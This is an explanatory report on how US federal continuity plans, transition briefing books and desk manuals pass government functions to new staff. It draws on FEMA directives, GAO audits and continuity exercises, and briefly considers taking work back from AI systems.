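# Continuity Plans, Briefing Books and Handover Files: Can Written Records Let New People Run a Government Function?

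## What handover documents are and what running a function means

A handover file is a set of documents written so that someone else can take over a piece of government work. American agencies produce three main kinds. A continuity plan (short for continuity-of-operations plan) sets out how an agency will keep its most urgent work going when its usual staff, buildings or computer systems are unavailable. A briefing book describes an agency for the people a new administration sends to lead it. A desk manual explains one job to the next person to hold it, including its deadlines, contacts and unfinished business.

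All three exist because staff keep much of an office's knowledge in their heads, and staff retire, fall ill or leave with the president who appointed them. The documents have different readers, and some of those readers have more help than others. A cabinet secretary with thousands of experienced subordinates needs far less from a document than a clerk who takes over a job alone. Whether a file would let newcomers run the work, and not just be informed about it, depends heavily on which experienced staff are there to help them.

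### Who writes, who reads and who is left to help

The Department of Energy oversees the country's nuclear weapons stockpile as well as its energy policy. The department's *Continuity Programs* (2026), an order of 5 August 2026, requires every headquarters office to keep a continuity plan, or a section in its parent office's plan, and the head of the organization must sign it. The plan centers on essential functions, which are government work that cannot wait beyond a stated time without serious harm to the agency's mission.

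If the headquarters building is lost but the staff are safe, a relocation group moves to another site and carries on with its own work. In the harder case, headquarters staff cannot work at all, and the department turns to devolution. This transfers an essential function, and the authority to perform it, to designated staff who already work at another site, such as the Albuquerque complex of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that handles weapons. The headquarters office chooses these staff in advance with the site's leaders, informs them in writing and obtains their signed acceptance. It also signs an agreement with the site, shares its analyses of the work and helps to train the substitutes. It does all this before an emergency because there may be nobody at headquarters to call during one. Plans must aim for full capability at the alternate location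 within 12 hours and provide for at least 30 days of operation.

The same department also writes briefing books. Before the November 2016 election, its staff prepared material for whichever side won. The first to read such a book are the agency review team, whom a president-elect sends into an agency before inauguration to learn its work and pending decisions. The new secretary and the other political appointees read it later. The outgoing appointees leave at about the time the new ones arrive, but the career staff, who are civil servants, stay when the administration changes. They supplied much of the book, and a new secretary who cannot follow a page can usually ask the person who drafted it.

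Diplomats depend on desk manuals, often called handover notes. An American Foreign Service officer typically spends two or three years at an embassy and then moves to another post. Before leaving, a careful officer writes down which reports are due in which month, who in the host country's ministries returns calls, and which cases are half finished. Sometimes the officer and the successor have an overlap in which they work side by side, but the posting calendar does not guarantee one, and the successor may arrive weeks after the officer has left. The successor can still turn to colleagues and locally hired staff, who know the embassy well even if none of them has held that job.

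### Knowing about a function, directing it and performing it

After reading a handover file, a newcomer may know about a function, be able to direct it, or be able to perform it. Payroll, which the Department of Energy counts among the supporting activities that must continue in an emergency, illustrates the difference. Someone who knows about payroll can explain which office runs it, which system it uses, what it costs and what went wrong last year. Someone who can direct it can choose between paying everybody an estimated amount and paying some people late, sign for that choice, and judge whether the payroll staff are coping. Someone who can perform it can correct the rejected records, recognize the one warning message that matters among a dozen that don't, find the official who can release the payment file, and get the money into people's accounts on the due date.

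A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Many good directors could not do their staff's work, and an expert clerk may have no authority to decide anything. A reader can also seem competent by knowing a great deal, but answering questions about payroll is much easier than running it when something goes wrong.

A briefing book prepares its reader to direct a department. It covers the budget, the organization and the decisions due soon, so that the reader can make choices and ask sensible questions. Career staff then carry out those choices. A new secretary of energy, for example, is not expected to inspect warheads. This division of labor is reasonable, and it explains why a book can do its job with little detail on procedure. But the book is enough only when career staff are in place, and it does not describe them in any depth. If they left with the old administration,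 the new leaders would be well informed but would have nobody to carry out their decisions.

Continuity plans, by contrast, assume that trained substitutes exist. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the continuity rules for the whole executive branch, and its *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023) defines who these people are. Relocation staff are the people who usually do the work, moved to a new place. Devolution staff take over for them from a distant site. An "out of area successor" is an official with decision-making authority, based away from headquarters, who assumes a leadership position if the leaders there are unavailable. The scheme therefore provides separately for leading and for doing the work, and fills both roles from a list of names. FEMA's later *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024)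 likewise has agencies mobilize "specific, pre-identified personnel" in a disruption, so these plans are not designed for someone who has not been chosen and trained in advance.

How well the substitutes must know the work is less clear. In the Department of Energy, the relocation group must take part in a yearly exercise that validates the office's capability to continue its essential functions. The devolution group must have an exercise at least every two years, with the stated purpose of making members familiar with the procedures for taking over and handing back. Headquarters offices must also help train the devolution group to perform whatever functions they transfer, and must give annual training that covers how the office performs them. But an office could meet the exercise requirement as written by making its substitutes familiar with the procedures, even if they had never produced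 the function's real output.

Only the desk manual is meant to let its reader do the job, and even it is normally written for someone already trained in the profession. An officer who takes over a consular desk has had consular training, and the notes add what is particular to that desk, such as an awkward file, an unreliable form, or a deadline that comes a week earlier than the calendar suggests. Someone from another line of work would probably fail with the same notes, even if they were well written.

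A group of people can run a function if it can deliver the function's outputs on time and to the usual standard without the former operator. The group needs at least one person who can direct the work and enough people who can perform it. It also needs access and authority, which explanation cannot supply. A newcomer who understands every step of payroll still cannot run it without a log-in and the power to sign. At the Energy Department, for instance, substitutes must hold the appropriate security clearances and have access to essential records and communications systems, and the department's lawyers must approve the delegations of authority that let one official act in place of another.

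The question has become pressing because agencies now give more of their work to AI. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to adopt it faster, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An agency may one day need to take such work back because the system fails, the supplier withdraws or the government orders the system removed. Handover files are an attractive model for doing so because agencies already know how to write them and auditors already know how to inspect them. But career staff, trained substitutes and helpful colleagues all have knowledge that the documents leave out, and after some years of AI operation an agency may have reassigned or dismissed the staff who once did the work, or never have hired any. Agencies can lose experience without measuring the loss. *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects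 on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) takes its headline from a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, which also found that FEMA had no strategic workforce plan. AI is not given as the cause, but the case shows that an agency can decide how many experienced people to keep without considering the continuity plans that depend on them.

### The law behind the documents

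Briefing books developed around the Presidential Transition Act of 1963. The original Act mainly gave the president-elect and vice president-elect public money, office space and services for the weeks between election and inauguration. Congress has amended it several times, and agencies must now, among other duties, prepare briefing material before the election. No comparable statute covers desk manuals, which depend on the rules of the agency, the habits of the office and the conscience of the person leaving.

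Continuity planning comes from the Cold War, and presidents have governed it mostly by directive. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the first national security document to set up continuity programs appears to be NSC 5521, an Eisenhower-era relocation plan for the National Security Council. John F. Kennedy issued two memoranda on the subject in 1962, Richard Nixon two more on contingency and crisis planning in 1969 and 1973, and Jimmy Carter a directive on continuity of government in June 1980. In those decades, planners mainly wanted to make sure the government could survive an attack.

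Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12656 of 18 November 1988 made each agency head responsible for keeping essential functions going in a national security emergency, through succession to office, emergency delegations of authority and the safekeeping of records. It also made FEMA responsible for coordinating and supporting the agencies' plans. George W. Bush updated the policy on 9 May 2007 with a directive that covered many more kinds of interruption. The Congressional Research Service lists localized acts of nature, accidents and technological emergencies, as well as military and terrorist attacks. Barack Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 40 replaced it on 15 July 2016. Under that directive, FEMA publishes the detailed requirements that agencies must meet and assesses each agency's continuity capabilities every two years.

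In December 2020 the first Trump administration issued Executive Order 13961, which directed agencies to plan on the assumption that they might not get adequate warning, and to build continuity into daily operations. An accompanying strategy put less weight on moving staff to a bunker or spare office and more on spreading the work across several places beforehand. Spreading the work reduces how much anyone has to hand over in a crisis, because a second team that does part of it every week has little need of a file to learn it from. FEMA's directives of 2023 and 2024 follow the same approach.

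### The review of 2025 and the rules now in force

President Joe Biden issued a new policy, National Security Memorandum 32, on 19 January 2025, the day before he left office. Little about it is public. A companion order issued the same day revoked five of the eight sections of Executive Order 13961, including its statement of policy and the section that created an Executive Committee, and referred instead to a "Restricted Principals Committee" described in the new memorandum (White House, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' public list of Biden's directives omits the memorandum, but the list ends in October 2024 and skips several earlier numbers, so the omission mainly shows how incomplete the public record of such documents is.

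Two months later the Trump administration ordered a review of all national continuity policies. The White House's *Executive Order 14239—Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), of 18 March, gave the national security adviser 180 days, until mid-September 2025, to carry out the review and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The order lists Memorandum 32 among the policies for review but not Directive 40, which suggests that the White House regarded the Biden memorandum as the current policy. It put Executive Order 12656 into a separate 240-day review of preparedness. It also gave the secretary of homeland security a year to propose changes to the government's "overlapping and overbroad" categories of function, including those that agencies build their continuity plans around.

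No replacement continuity policy has become public. In June 2026, about a year late, the White House published the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which the same order had commissioned. The strategy calls for distributing command and operations across regions of the country and for simpler plans for catastrophic incidents. It also rejects the "all-hazards" approach (one set of preparations for every type of emergency) on which FEMA's continuity directives are based. But it does not mention, repeal or amend Directive 40, Memorandum 32 or the FEMA directives. The president may have signed a classified replacement, but the rules that agencies publish show no sign of one.

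The Energy Department's order is the best available evidence on that point, because it came out nearly eleven months after the review was due and two months after the strategy. The department lists Directive 40, Executive Order 12656 and FEMA's directives of 2023 and 2024 as "currently in circulation", but leaves out Memorandum 32. It tells its offices to comply with the listed documents and keeps the categories of function that the White House had wanted to change. It also cites Executive Order 13961 without noting that Biden had revoked most of it, so the list is a better guide to what planners use than to what is legally in force. Earlier presidents' directives stay in effect until someone rescinds or supersedes them, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Memorandum 32 has the same title as Directive 40 and may well have superseded it, but this is hard to confirm without a public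 text. The uncertainty makes little practical difference to an official drafting a continuity plan in late 2026, who would still work from FEMA's instructions.

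## How a federal continuity plan describes a function and passes it to other staff

In August 2024 FEMA issued two continuity directives to replace two from 2017. FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) on essential functions and their risks tells agencies how to describe a function in writing. The other, on program management, covers the people, records and procedures agencies need for other staff to take over a function. Both use a December 2023 framework that sorts what a function needs into four "planning factors": staff, equipment and systems, information, and sites.

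For each essential function, the agency names a mission owner, the senior official who is responsible for the function and leads its planning and budgeting. FEMA also has mission owners lead the analysis of their functions and the work of reducing the risks. A continuity coordinator of at least assistant-secretary rank oversees the program across the agency, and a program manager runs it day to day. Neither is likely to know how a particular office does its work, and the mission owner may not know it in detail either, so FEMA wants mission owners to carry out the analysis with the staff who do the work. How much of the staff's knowledge gets written down depends a good deal on how well the mission owner questions them.

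### Choosing the essential functions

Planners begin by listing the agency's major functions. For each one, they write a plain description, cite the statute, regulation or presidential directive that requires it, and name its outputs, which are the products or services it delivers. FEMA's one-page worksheet for this has a line for each function and boxes to mark it essential or nonessential. Citing a legal source helps exclude work that an office does only from habit. The outputs matter more for a takeover, because a newcomer can check whether a payment arrived but will struggle to check whether an office "provided leadership".

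The planners then pick out the mission essential functions, which are the essential functions that directly accomplish the mission set by the agency's statute or charter. FEMA gives the example of one of its own, leading and coordinating national recovery after a disaster. The purpose is clear, but a substitute could not act on it without the list of outputs underneath.

Some essential functions arise only on certain occasions, but the agency must then perform them whatever the conditions. Planners also have to look beyond headquarters. FEMA points out that headquarters generally exercises command, while staff elsewhere perform most essential functions. A list drawn up only by headquarters staff could easily describe how functions are directed but leave out the work of performing them.

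A few functions have the higher status of "primary mission essential function", which means they must run continuously to support at least one of eight "national essential functions", such as defending the country or protecting the economy. The agency proposes the function, an interagency board that FEMA manages reviews the proposal, and the president's homeland security adviser approves it. Some agencies have no functions with this status. Agencies must review both kinds of function every two years.

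Agencies list computer support, building security and similar services as essential supporting activities, separate from the essential functions that would stop without them. The people who provide these services may not know that essential functions depend on their work, so FEMA requires agencies to tell them, along with any outside partners on whom a function depends.

### Time limits and the 12-hour rule

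Every essential function and supporting activity gets a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest it can be interrupted before the damage to the mission becomes unacceptable. For information, the recovery time objective is how long staff can manage without the data, and the recovery point objective is how much recent data they can lose. A benefits office might have a maximum tolerable downtime of three days for paying claims, a recovery time objective of one day because staff need the case files to catch up, and a recovery point objective of one hour because they can re-enter no more than the last hour's work from paper.

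In addition to these limits, an agency must follow the same general rule that the Energy Department applies. It must resume all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan and keep them going for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. The plan must also cover longer disruptions.

Twelve hours is the outer limit, so a function with a shorter tolerable downtime needs a faster arrangement. The 12 hours also start when somebody activates the plan, which may be hours after the function stops and downtime begins. If officials spend five hours deciding to activate it, they can comply with the rule and still leave the function idle for 17 hours.

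The 30-day period affects how much substitutes need to know. They may get by on the first night knowing only the most urgent tasks and a telephone number, but over a month they are likely to have to handle a pay cycle, a monthly close and a few kinds of cases that nobody thought to mention.

### The business process analysis, worked through one report

Once the agency's leaders have approved the list, each mission owner carries out a business process analysis, the federal method of recording everything a function needs. FEMA presents the analysis as 11 steps, which agencies may merge or reorder. Its example of an output is a report that supports decisions on major disaster declarations, which release federal aid to a stricken state. The president must receive this report within two hours of a disaster.

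The report would first appear on the function worksheet under a heading such as "advise the president on disaster declarations", with the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, as its legal source. The planner would then start a data sheet with a one-sentence statement of the function, a longer narrative, the consequences of failure, the tolerable downtime, the outside dependencies and a contact. The analysis comes next, but FEMA fills in only the output, so the other entries in the right-hand column below are invented for illustration.

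| Step | What planners record | Entry for the disaster report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs | Product, deadline, quality standard, and whether a reduced version will do | Report to the president within two hours; two pages will do if they cover casualties, damage and the state's capacity to cope |
| 2. Leadership | Positions that must direct or decide, with location and communications | Official who approves the report, on a secure line within 30 minutes |
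| 3. Staff | Numbers, titles, skills, experience, licenses and clearances | Two analysts who can judge early damage reports; one writer who knows the criteria for a declaration |
| 4. Equipment and systems | Owner, name, classification, host site and time limit | Incident-reporting system; secure link to the White House |
| 5. Information | Source, place, access rules and recovery limits | State damage reports no more than 15 minutes old; population data; past declarations |
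| 6. Sites | Size, security, networks, lodging and supplies | Secure room with six workstations, staffed at all hours |
| 7. Supporting activities | Internal services the function cannot do without | Network support; building security |
| 8. External dependencies | Outside partners and what each provides | State emergency offices; weather service; telephone carriers |
| 9. Narrative | How staff produce the output, and when they need each input | Collect reports for 50 minutes, draft for 40, review for 15, deliver in 15 |
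| 10. Budget | Cost of at least 30 days' operation | Overtime and a second shift |
| 11. Validation | Confirmation by the mission owner and operators | Approval by the mission owner and the analysts |

The first step makes a function testable by setting a standard, such as "within two hours", that substitутes' work can be checked against. Deciding in advance that two pages are enough is nearly as useful, because people new to a job tend not to know what they can safely leave out.

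The second and third steps record separately who directs the work and who performs it. Software goes under the fourth step, and an AI system that had replaced the analysts presumably would too.

FEMA gives sample entries for several steps, apparently drawn from different functions. One requires a deputy assistant secretary at an alternate site within four hours. Another requires four licensed civil engineers, with secret clearance and experience of road and bridge safety, within eight hours. A third describes an operations center of 2,500 square feet, ready within two hours and stocked to supply 12 people for 30 days. Each entry is sensible by itself, but if a planner copied all three onto the sheet for the disaster report, the room might not open until the report was due, the official might arrive two hours late, and the engineers six hours late. Someone has to check these times against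 the deadline, and the natural place to do so is the ninth step, which sets out when staff need each input.

The schedule gets tighter if other people have to take over. Suppose the disaster has also knocked out headquarters, and a distant team needs 40 minutes to find this out. With 30 minutes still set aside for review and delivery, the team has 50 minutes to collect the reports and write the draft. The experienced staff had allowed 90 minutes for this work. The newcomers would have to do it almost twice as fast, and the 12-hour rule would not help them.

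### Scoring the risks

The mission owner next leads a business impact analysis, which looks at what could stop the function. Planners list the threats and hazards, and score each from 1 to 5 for its likelihood, for the function's vulnerability to it, and for its impact. FEMA offers a simple formula:

Risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

Scores can therefore range from 1 to 125. For the disaster report, a planner might rate the likelihood of a hurricane hitting headquarters as low (2). Vulnerability is high (4) because all the analysts work in one building, and the impact is severe (5) because the report would miss its deadline. The risk score is 2 × 4 × 5, or 40. If a second team in Denver routinely wrote half of the reports, vulnerability might fall to 2 and impact to 3, and the risk score would drop to 12.

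The product can mislead because very different risks can get the same score. A very likely minor fault with vulnerability and impact both at 2 scores 20, and so does a very unlikely catastrophe that stops the function altogether, with vulnerability at 4 and impact at 5. FEMA calls the formula a simplified example, encourages agencies to adapt it, and wants a written explanation beside the vulnerability and impact scores.

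A less obvious weakness is that the impact scale measures only interruption. A 5 means the agency cannot perform the function within its tolerable downtime, and a 4 means the function resumes in time. Lower scores mean little or no interruption. No level describes a function that resumes promptly but is then done badly. If substitutes delivered a seriously mistaken report after 110 minutes, that would count as a success unless the planners applied the quality standard from the first step of the process analysis. FEMA intends them to use that standard here, but the scale doesn't mention it.

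FEMA also suggests that planners consider whether leaders have capable successors, whether the work depends on central decisions or on individual initiative, and whether both the usual staff and their alternates have the skills, expertise, clearances and authority to do it. The last question is nearly the same as whether newcomers could run the function. Planners answer it in a short written statement, so its reliability depends heavily on whether they have watched the alternates work.

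### Four ways to keep a function going

The agency's leaders may accept a risk, stop the activity that causes it, or share it with others, for example through insurance. To reduce a risk they find unacceptable, they may use one or more of FEMA's four "continuity options".

Distribution, the approach of the 2020 strategy, spreads a function over several places in normal times. FEMA favors it because it needs no warning, but accepts that agencies cannot distribute every operation. Hardening keeps the usual staff where they are and protects the existing operation with measures such as backup power, stronger computer security and extra copies of data. FEMA advises agencies to rely on hardening alone only when nothing else is feasible, as when a function is tied to one location or to a machine they cannot easily reproduce.

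Relocation keeps the usual staff, who already understand the work, but it works poorly in a sudden disaster because they have to travel to another site. Working from home can supplement any of these options but cannot be the only one, because it is voluntary and depends on public power and communications.

Of the four options, only devolution depends on passing the work to people who normally do something else. Their equipment is also mainly for their ordinary jobs, so the agency must make sure it can support the new work. The other three options largely avoid the need for newcomers to run the function, so they do little to test whether documents can make that possible.

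An agency responsible for the disaster report would probably choose distribution and keep devolution as a backup. It could also devolve the work for a few hours while the headquarters group traveled to its alternate site. FEMA expressly allows this combination.

### Authority and records

Agencies use two sets of documents to give substitutes the legal power to act. The first, an order of succession, lists in sequence the positions whose holders may take over a leadership post. FEMA requires at least three successors for each post, and for key posts one of them should, where possible, be far enough away to escape the same disaster. Agencies list positions instead of names so that the order stays valid when staff change. For posts that need Senate confirmation, the order must also comply with the Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which sets conditions and time limits for acting officials.

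A delegation of authority must state the power it gives, any exceptions, the circumstances that start and end it, and whether the holder may pass the power on. Officials on the list must have yearly training on the powers they may have to use.

FEMA also prefers job titles to names when an agency delegates authority. But committing funds, signing contracts and classifying information often require specific training or certification, so an agency may have to delegate those powers to named individuals. The authority then goes only to somebody who has shown some competence. For most other work, a successor gets the authority along with the position, whether or not they can use it well.

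Agencies must also protect two kinds of essential record. People use emergency operating records to learn how to keep the agency running. These include plans, orders of succession, delegations and staffing assignments. Legal and financial rights records protect the government and the public, and include payroll, retirement and contract files. FEMA wants agencies to keep several copies of these records in different places and on different media, and to assess the risks to them every year.

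The agency prepares an essential records packet to help people find all this in a crisis, and keeps a copy at each alternate site. The packet contains telephone numbers for leaders and continuity staff, an inventory of the records with their exact locations, and information on how to get the keys or access devices. It also includes a copy of the continuity plan and lists the equipment needed to read the records and specialists who can recover damaged ones. A good packet would save hours, but it is an index, and its reader still has to understand the records.

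Procedures can count as emergency operating records, but each agency decides which records are essential. An analysis might therefore cite a drafting guide that nobody has protected. If the only copy is on a server at headquarters, the citation is useless in the disaster the planners were preparing for. A mission owner would catch the problem if they remembered to list the guide among the information needed in the fifth step.

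### Handing the work to a distant team

A devolution plan must specify what triggers the handover. An active trigger is a decision by the White House or the agency's leaders. A passive trigger applies when the leaders can't be reached, and the distant team takes over once conditions agreed in advance are met. The plan must also specify how control passes to the team and back, and what resources the team will need. FEMA requires a roster of trained members with enough alternates to replace them.

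FEMA's older *Devolution of Operations Plan Template* (2013) is based on earlier directives, but its sample wording shows how a takeover might go. The director of the distant team tries to reach the agency's senior leaders, or its operations center, on every available device. If nobody answers, or news coverage shows a catastrophe around headquarters, the director activates the plan. One danger is that headquarters has only lost its telephones, and two groups then act as the agency at once. The template's summary table lowers this risk by having the director also check the situation with a designated coordination point.

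Team members report to their site immediately, at any hour, and assume the agency's authority. An operations center informs regional offices and other agencies. At first, all the work passes to one designated office. The director then holds a conference call. Each office follows a script to report how many of its people it has accounted for, whether they can perform the functions of their headquarters counterpart, and what obstacles they face. The director then decides which headquarters offices can still do their own work and which must hand it over.

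The substitutes thus report for themselves, on the day, whether they can do the work, and they have little time to find out. Under the template, they do get annual training, and at least once a quarter each headquarters office tells its counterpart about day-to-day operations, current issues and changes to the functions or records. These quarterly updates are the closest thing in these documents to an overlap between old and new staff. FEMA's 2024 list of devolution requirements keeps the annual training but has no equivalent of the quarterly updates.

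According to the template, the biggest obstacle is finding enough people at the distant site. These people have their own jobs, so planners must arrange for a third office to cover those jobs during the emergency. Planners also choose team members partly for their knowledge and expertise in performing the essential functions, which leaves fewer candidates, particularly for a function that only one office has ever performed.

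The work eventually returns to headquarters through a process called reconstitution. The agency appoints a reconstitution manager in advance, preferably somebody with no other emergency role. Under the template, efforts to restore headquarters begin within 24 hours of the takeover. The manager's team assesses the damage to buildings, records and staff, and the agency hires and trains replacements if necessary. It then brings functions back in order of priority.

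This return is a second handover, in which the usual staff know the work but not what the substitutes decided, promised or left unfinished. FEMA requires agencies to have a procedure for returning responsibilities and to write an after-action report on how well the arrangements worked. It does not specifically require a list of open cases, so a careful agency would have to add one.

### Where the instructions and the skills are

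The continuity plan only has to summarize the agency's essential functions. The business process analysis gives more detail, but FEMA allows it to be less specific than the agency's operating procedures and other working plans. FEMA says the analysis "should" cite those documents and explain where and how to get them, which is weaker than the "must" it uses for many other requirements.

Agencies have good reasons to keep the analysis short. Procedures change often, so a second copy in the analysis would soon be out of date. FEMA also warns that facts that are harmless separately may need a higher classification when collected together. And agencies use the analysis mainly to decide what to buy, where to put it and whom to prepare. A page of requirements is more useful for those decisions than a thick manual.

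It is much less useful to a newcomer who has to produce the disaster report tonight. The data sheet would be the easiest place to start, since FEMA wants its narrative to give nonexperts a reasonable understanding of the function. But the narrative explains what the function does and leaves the details of how staff perform it to the process analysis. People who already know the work write and validate that analysis, and they can easily overlook a missing step because they fill it in from memory. The newcomer must then go to the operating procedures, if the office has written any and a copy is available. FEMA says only that agencies should consider developing desk guides, handbooks and job aids for devolution staff.

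FEMA deals with this gap mostly by requiring qualified staff. Planners must specify the skills, experience and licenses that each position needs, and an agency that chooses devolution must ensure that the receiving staff have the necessary knowledge and abilities. An agency can use an entry for four licensed civil engineers to find the right people, but not to train someone to inspect a bridge.

This works well for engineers, because a license is decent evidence of training and many other employers have licensed engineers on staff. The analysts who produce the disaster report are harder to replace. One of them may know from long experience which counties overstate their damage in the first hour and which fall silent because they are in real trouble. No certificate covers that knowledge, and perhaps only two people in the agency have it. A planner can write "experience with early damage reports"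 in the staff box and then find that nobody outside headquarters qualifies. The form at least helps the planner spot the shortage, but fixing it takes training and practice.

FEMA's 2023 framework suggests that agencies cross-train staff so that a shortage in one place does not stop the work. The 2024 rules add annual training, and exercises in which the agency must confirm that designated staff have the training and authority they need. The agency must exercise each primary mission essential function every year and each other mission essential function every two years, but it may use any one of the options in its plan. It could therefore record a successful exercise by moving its experienced analysts to another building and having them produce the report on time, without asking the distant team to write it.

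## How continuity plans have done in audits, exercises and emergencies

### What agencies must test, and who judges the results

The 2024 program management directive requires agencies to run many checks besides the exercise they hold every year or two for each mission essential function. They must test their lists of key contacts every month, and their alert procedures, communications and computer links every quarter. Once a year they must test whether staff can recover essential records and reach them from the alternate site, whether the site's power, water and fuel supplies work, and whether people could do the work from home. Everyone with a part in a primary mission essential function must also confirm each year, from the place where they would work in an emergency, that everything they need is there and working.

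Most of these tests check equipment. A quarterly call can show that the secure line to an alternate site works, but not that the person who answers could write the disaster report. Agencies need exercises to test that, and they largely judge their own. The agency writes an after-action report on each exercise, and FEMA has the continuity coordinator and the function's own mission owner validate it. Agencies also send FEMA a monthly status report and rate their own plans and programs every quarter with a standard assessment tool.

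Every two years, the agency must show FEMA's evaluators its training records, exercise plans, after-action reports and plans for correcting faults. An evaluator can easily spot a missing report, but would find it much harder to tell from these documents that a substitute who attended every training session still could not do the job.

### What auditors found in the plans

For *Continuity of Operations* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked the 23 largest civilian departments and agencies for the headquarters plans they had in place on 1 October 2002. It also collected plans from 15 component agencies that ran programs of high importance to the public. Three of the 23 had no plan, almost three years after the deadline for having one. GAO compared the 34 plans it reviewed with FEMA's 1999 guidance, which covered eight topics: essential functions, procedures, succession, delegations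 of authority, alternate sites, communications, vital records, and tests and training.

Twenty-nine of the 34 plans named at least one essential function, but this was an easy test to pass because the auditors gave credit whether or not the functions were the right ones. The shortest list had 3 functions and the longest had 399. Across all the agencies, the plans omitted 20 of 38 "high-impact" programs, a group that ranged from weather forecasting to food stamps. The White House budget office had used that label in 1999 when preparing for the year 2000 computer problem, so omitting a program from a continuity plan was not necessarily a mistake. But one department left out nine of its ten high-impact programs while listing the writing of speeches for its secretary, which is hard to justify.

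In a second audit, GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2005), two analysts independently read each of 45 plans in place on 1 May 2004 and then agreed on a rating. They used the same 1999 guidance as the first audit, so the results are fairly comparable, although the second audit included more component agencies. The table shows how many plans fully met the guidance on seven points that would matter to a newcomer.

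| What the auditors looked for | 2002 (34 plans) | 2004 (45 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the essential functions | 25 (74%) | 40 (89%) |
| Their order of priority | 13 (38%) | 20 (44%) |
| Staff and resources they need | 8 (24%) | 13 (29%) |
| Critical systems and data | 7 (21%) | 14 (31%) |
| Dependence on other functions and organizations | 6 (18%) | 10 (22%) |
| Where and how staff get vital records | 2 (6%) | 3 (7%) |
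| Orientation for possible successors | 0 | 7 (16%) |

Agencies had become better at naming their functions, but most plans still gave only part of what someone would need to perform them. For example, 30 of the 45 plans only partially met the guidance on staff and resources, and two did not meet it at all. Experienced staff might manage despite such gaps because they know which database they use and whom to call when it fails, but substitutes would have to find this out during the emergency.

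GAO also asked the 23 agencies how they had chosen their functions. Sixteen said they had worked out the resources each function needed, but only two could document having done so. Seventeen said they had some strategy for validating the plan, but only one could document one. The auditors thought it unlikely that anyone could do a thorough risk analysis without leaving a record. Half of the 20 department-level plans and 12 of the 25 component plans were unsigned, which makes it doubtful that senior officials had approved them.

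The plans behind these figures are more than 20 years old. FEMA has since given agencies a detailed method for choosing and analyzing functions, and the agency's head or deputy must now sign the plan, so the audits are not evidence of how good today's plans are. They still show that an agency can have a plan, and report that it followed sound practice, even though the plan leaves out much of what a substitute needs.

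GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2006) concluded that selected agencies could plan better for alternate sites and telework. *FEMA Workforce* (August 2026), GAO's audit of FEMA's staff cuts, warned that the cuts and a lack of planning might affect the agency's readiness for its mission. The warning is about FEMA in general, but other agencies depend on FEMA's evaluators for the outside check on their continuity plans.

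### What the national exercises have revealed

In June 2006 FEMA ran Forward Challenge, a four-day exercise in which agencies across the government responded to a simulated threat from weapons of mass destruction. GAO had arranged to observe it, but the Department of Homeland Security withdrew permission two days beforehand, so the auditors had to work from documents they received the following March.

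According to GAO's *Continuity Of Operations* (2007), all eight agencies in its sample reported exercising their essential functions, but only four could document which functions they had exercised. The functions included keeping command of the organization and giving information to the public. Five agencies documented that they had moved staff to an alternate site. At one of them, 13 percent of continuity staff took part, and at another, 89 percent did. Only one agency documented a test of backup power, which happened because its main supply failed by accident.

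An official from another agency had used a checklist to evaluate each participating agency, but the evaluations often didn't record which functions the agency had tested. The department replied that the documentation was better than GAO had judged it to be, and that the evaluations just didn't meet an auditor's standards. GAO answered that agencies needed the records for their own use, partly because key staff leave and their replacements need to know what the agency has already tested.

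From 2008 the government-wide exercise was called Eagle Horizon. That year evaluators used a 55-page form, the *Continuity Evaluation Tool*, to rate each agency's continuity "programs, plans and procedures" rather than the work that substitutes produced. By 2015 the exercise was annual and mandatory for all executive branch agencies, according to FEMA's *Eagle Horizon Continuity Preparedness Exercise*. FEMA ran a preparatory exercise in odd-numbered years and a full-scale one in even-numbered years. FEMA says the series has shown that agencies can recover from simulated hurricanes, earthquakes, cyberattacks and a nuclear explosion.

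Outsiders have little means of checking how well continuity plans work. The government does not release the results of the national exercises that Congress required after Hurricane Katrina, according to the website Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report. According to the same summary, a May 2020 GAO review found that FEMA had no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions. The Department of Homeland Security agreed and set up a program to track them.

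FEMA's public slides on a simulated hurricane in the mid-Atlantic states, *National Level Exercise 2018* (2018), include a short section on continuity. Leaders consulted their plans when deciding how to respond, but in some cases their decision-making "revealed issues with devolution as a viable continuity option". Some organizations could not account for all their staff and had not considered that the storm might keep people from reporting for duty. Most did not show that they could use their backup communications. The slides don't include the number of agencies that had trouble with devolution or an explanation of the trouble, but doubts about devolution are still directly relevant to whether newcomers could run a function.

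### Whether newcomers did the work

A takeover exercise is a demanding test of a handover file. People who do not normally perform a function run it from the file while the usual operator stands aside. Some Eagle Horizon exercises have come closer to this than others.

In the 2024 exercise at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, about 20 headquarters staff moved from Fort Belvoir, Virginia, to a secure center in Richmond (Perry, 2024, *DLA Logistics Operations team exercises COOP capability during national event*). There they held a classified planning session for an upcoming military exercise. This was real work done away from their usual office, but by the people who normally did it.

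The Coast Guard went further in October 2022 by having different people take over. It simulated a cyberattack that took its headquarters offline and shifted the operations of its National Command Center to its Pacific Area command. Shapiro (2022), in *Coast Guard participates in Eagle Horizon Continuity of Operations Exercise*, quotes the service's continuity manager, who was pleased with the Pacific team and thought there were some things to work on. The team were professionals in the same service, presumably with much the same training, and Shapiro doesn't report which tasks they performed or give any measure of how well they did.

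In late 2018 the National Ocean Service, the part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) that produces the country's nautical charts, moved its devolution site from Charleston to a Seattle office that had never exercised the role. NOAA's *NOS and OR&R Exercise Devolution Protocols* (2019) describes the office's first attempt in May 2019. Staff practiced the takeover procedures and the transfer of information about the service's people, mission and infrastructure to NOAA's own devolution site in Asheville, North Carolina. They learned lessons about the clarity of roles, communication and training needs. The exercise was useful, but doing these tasks well would not show that a team could produce a chart.

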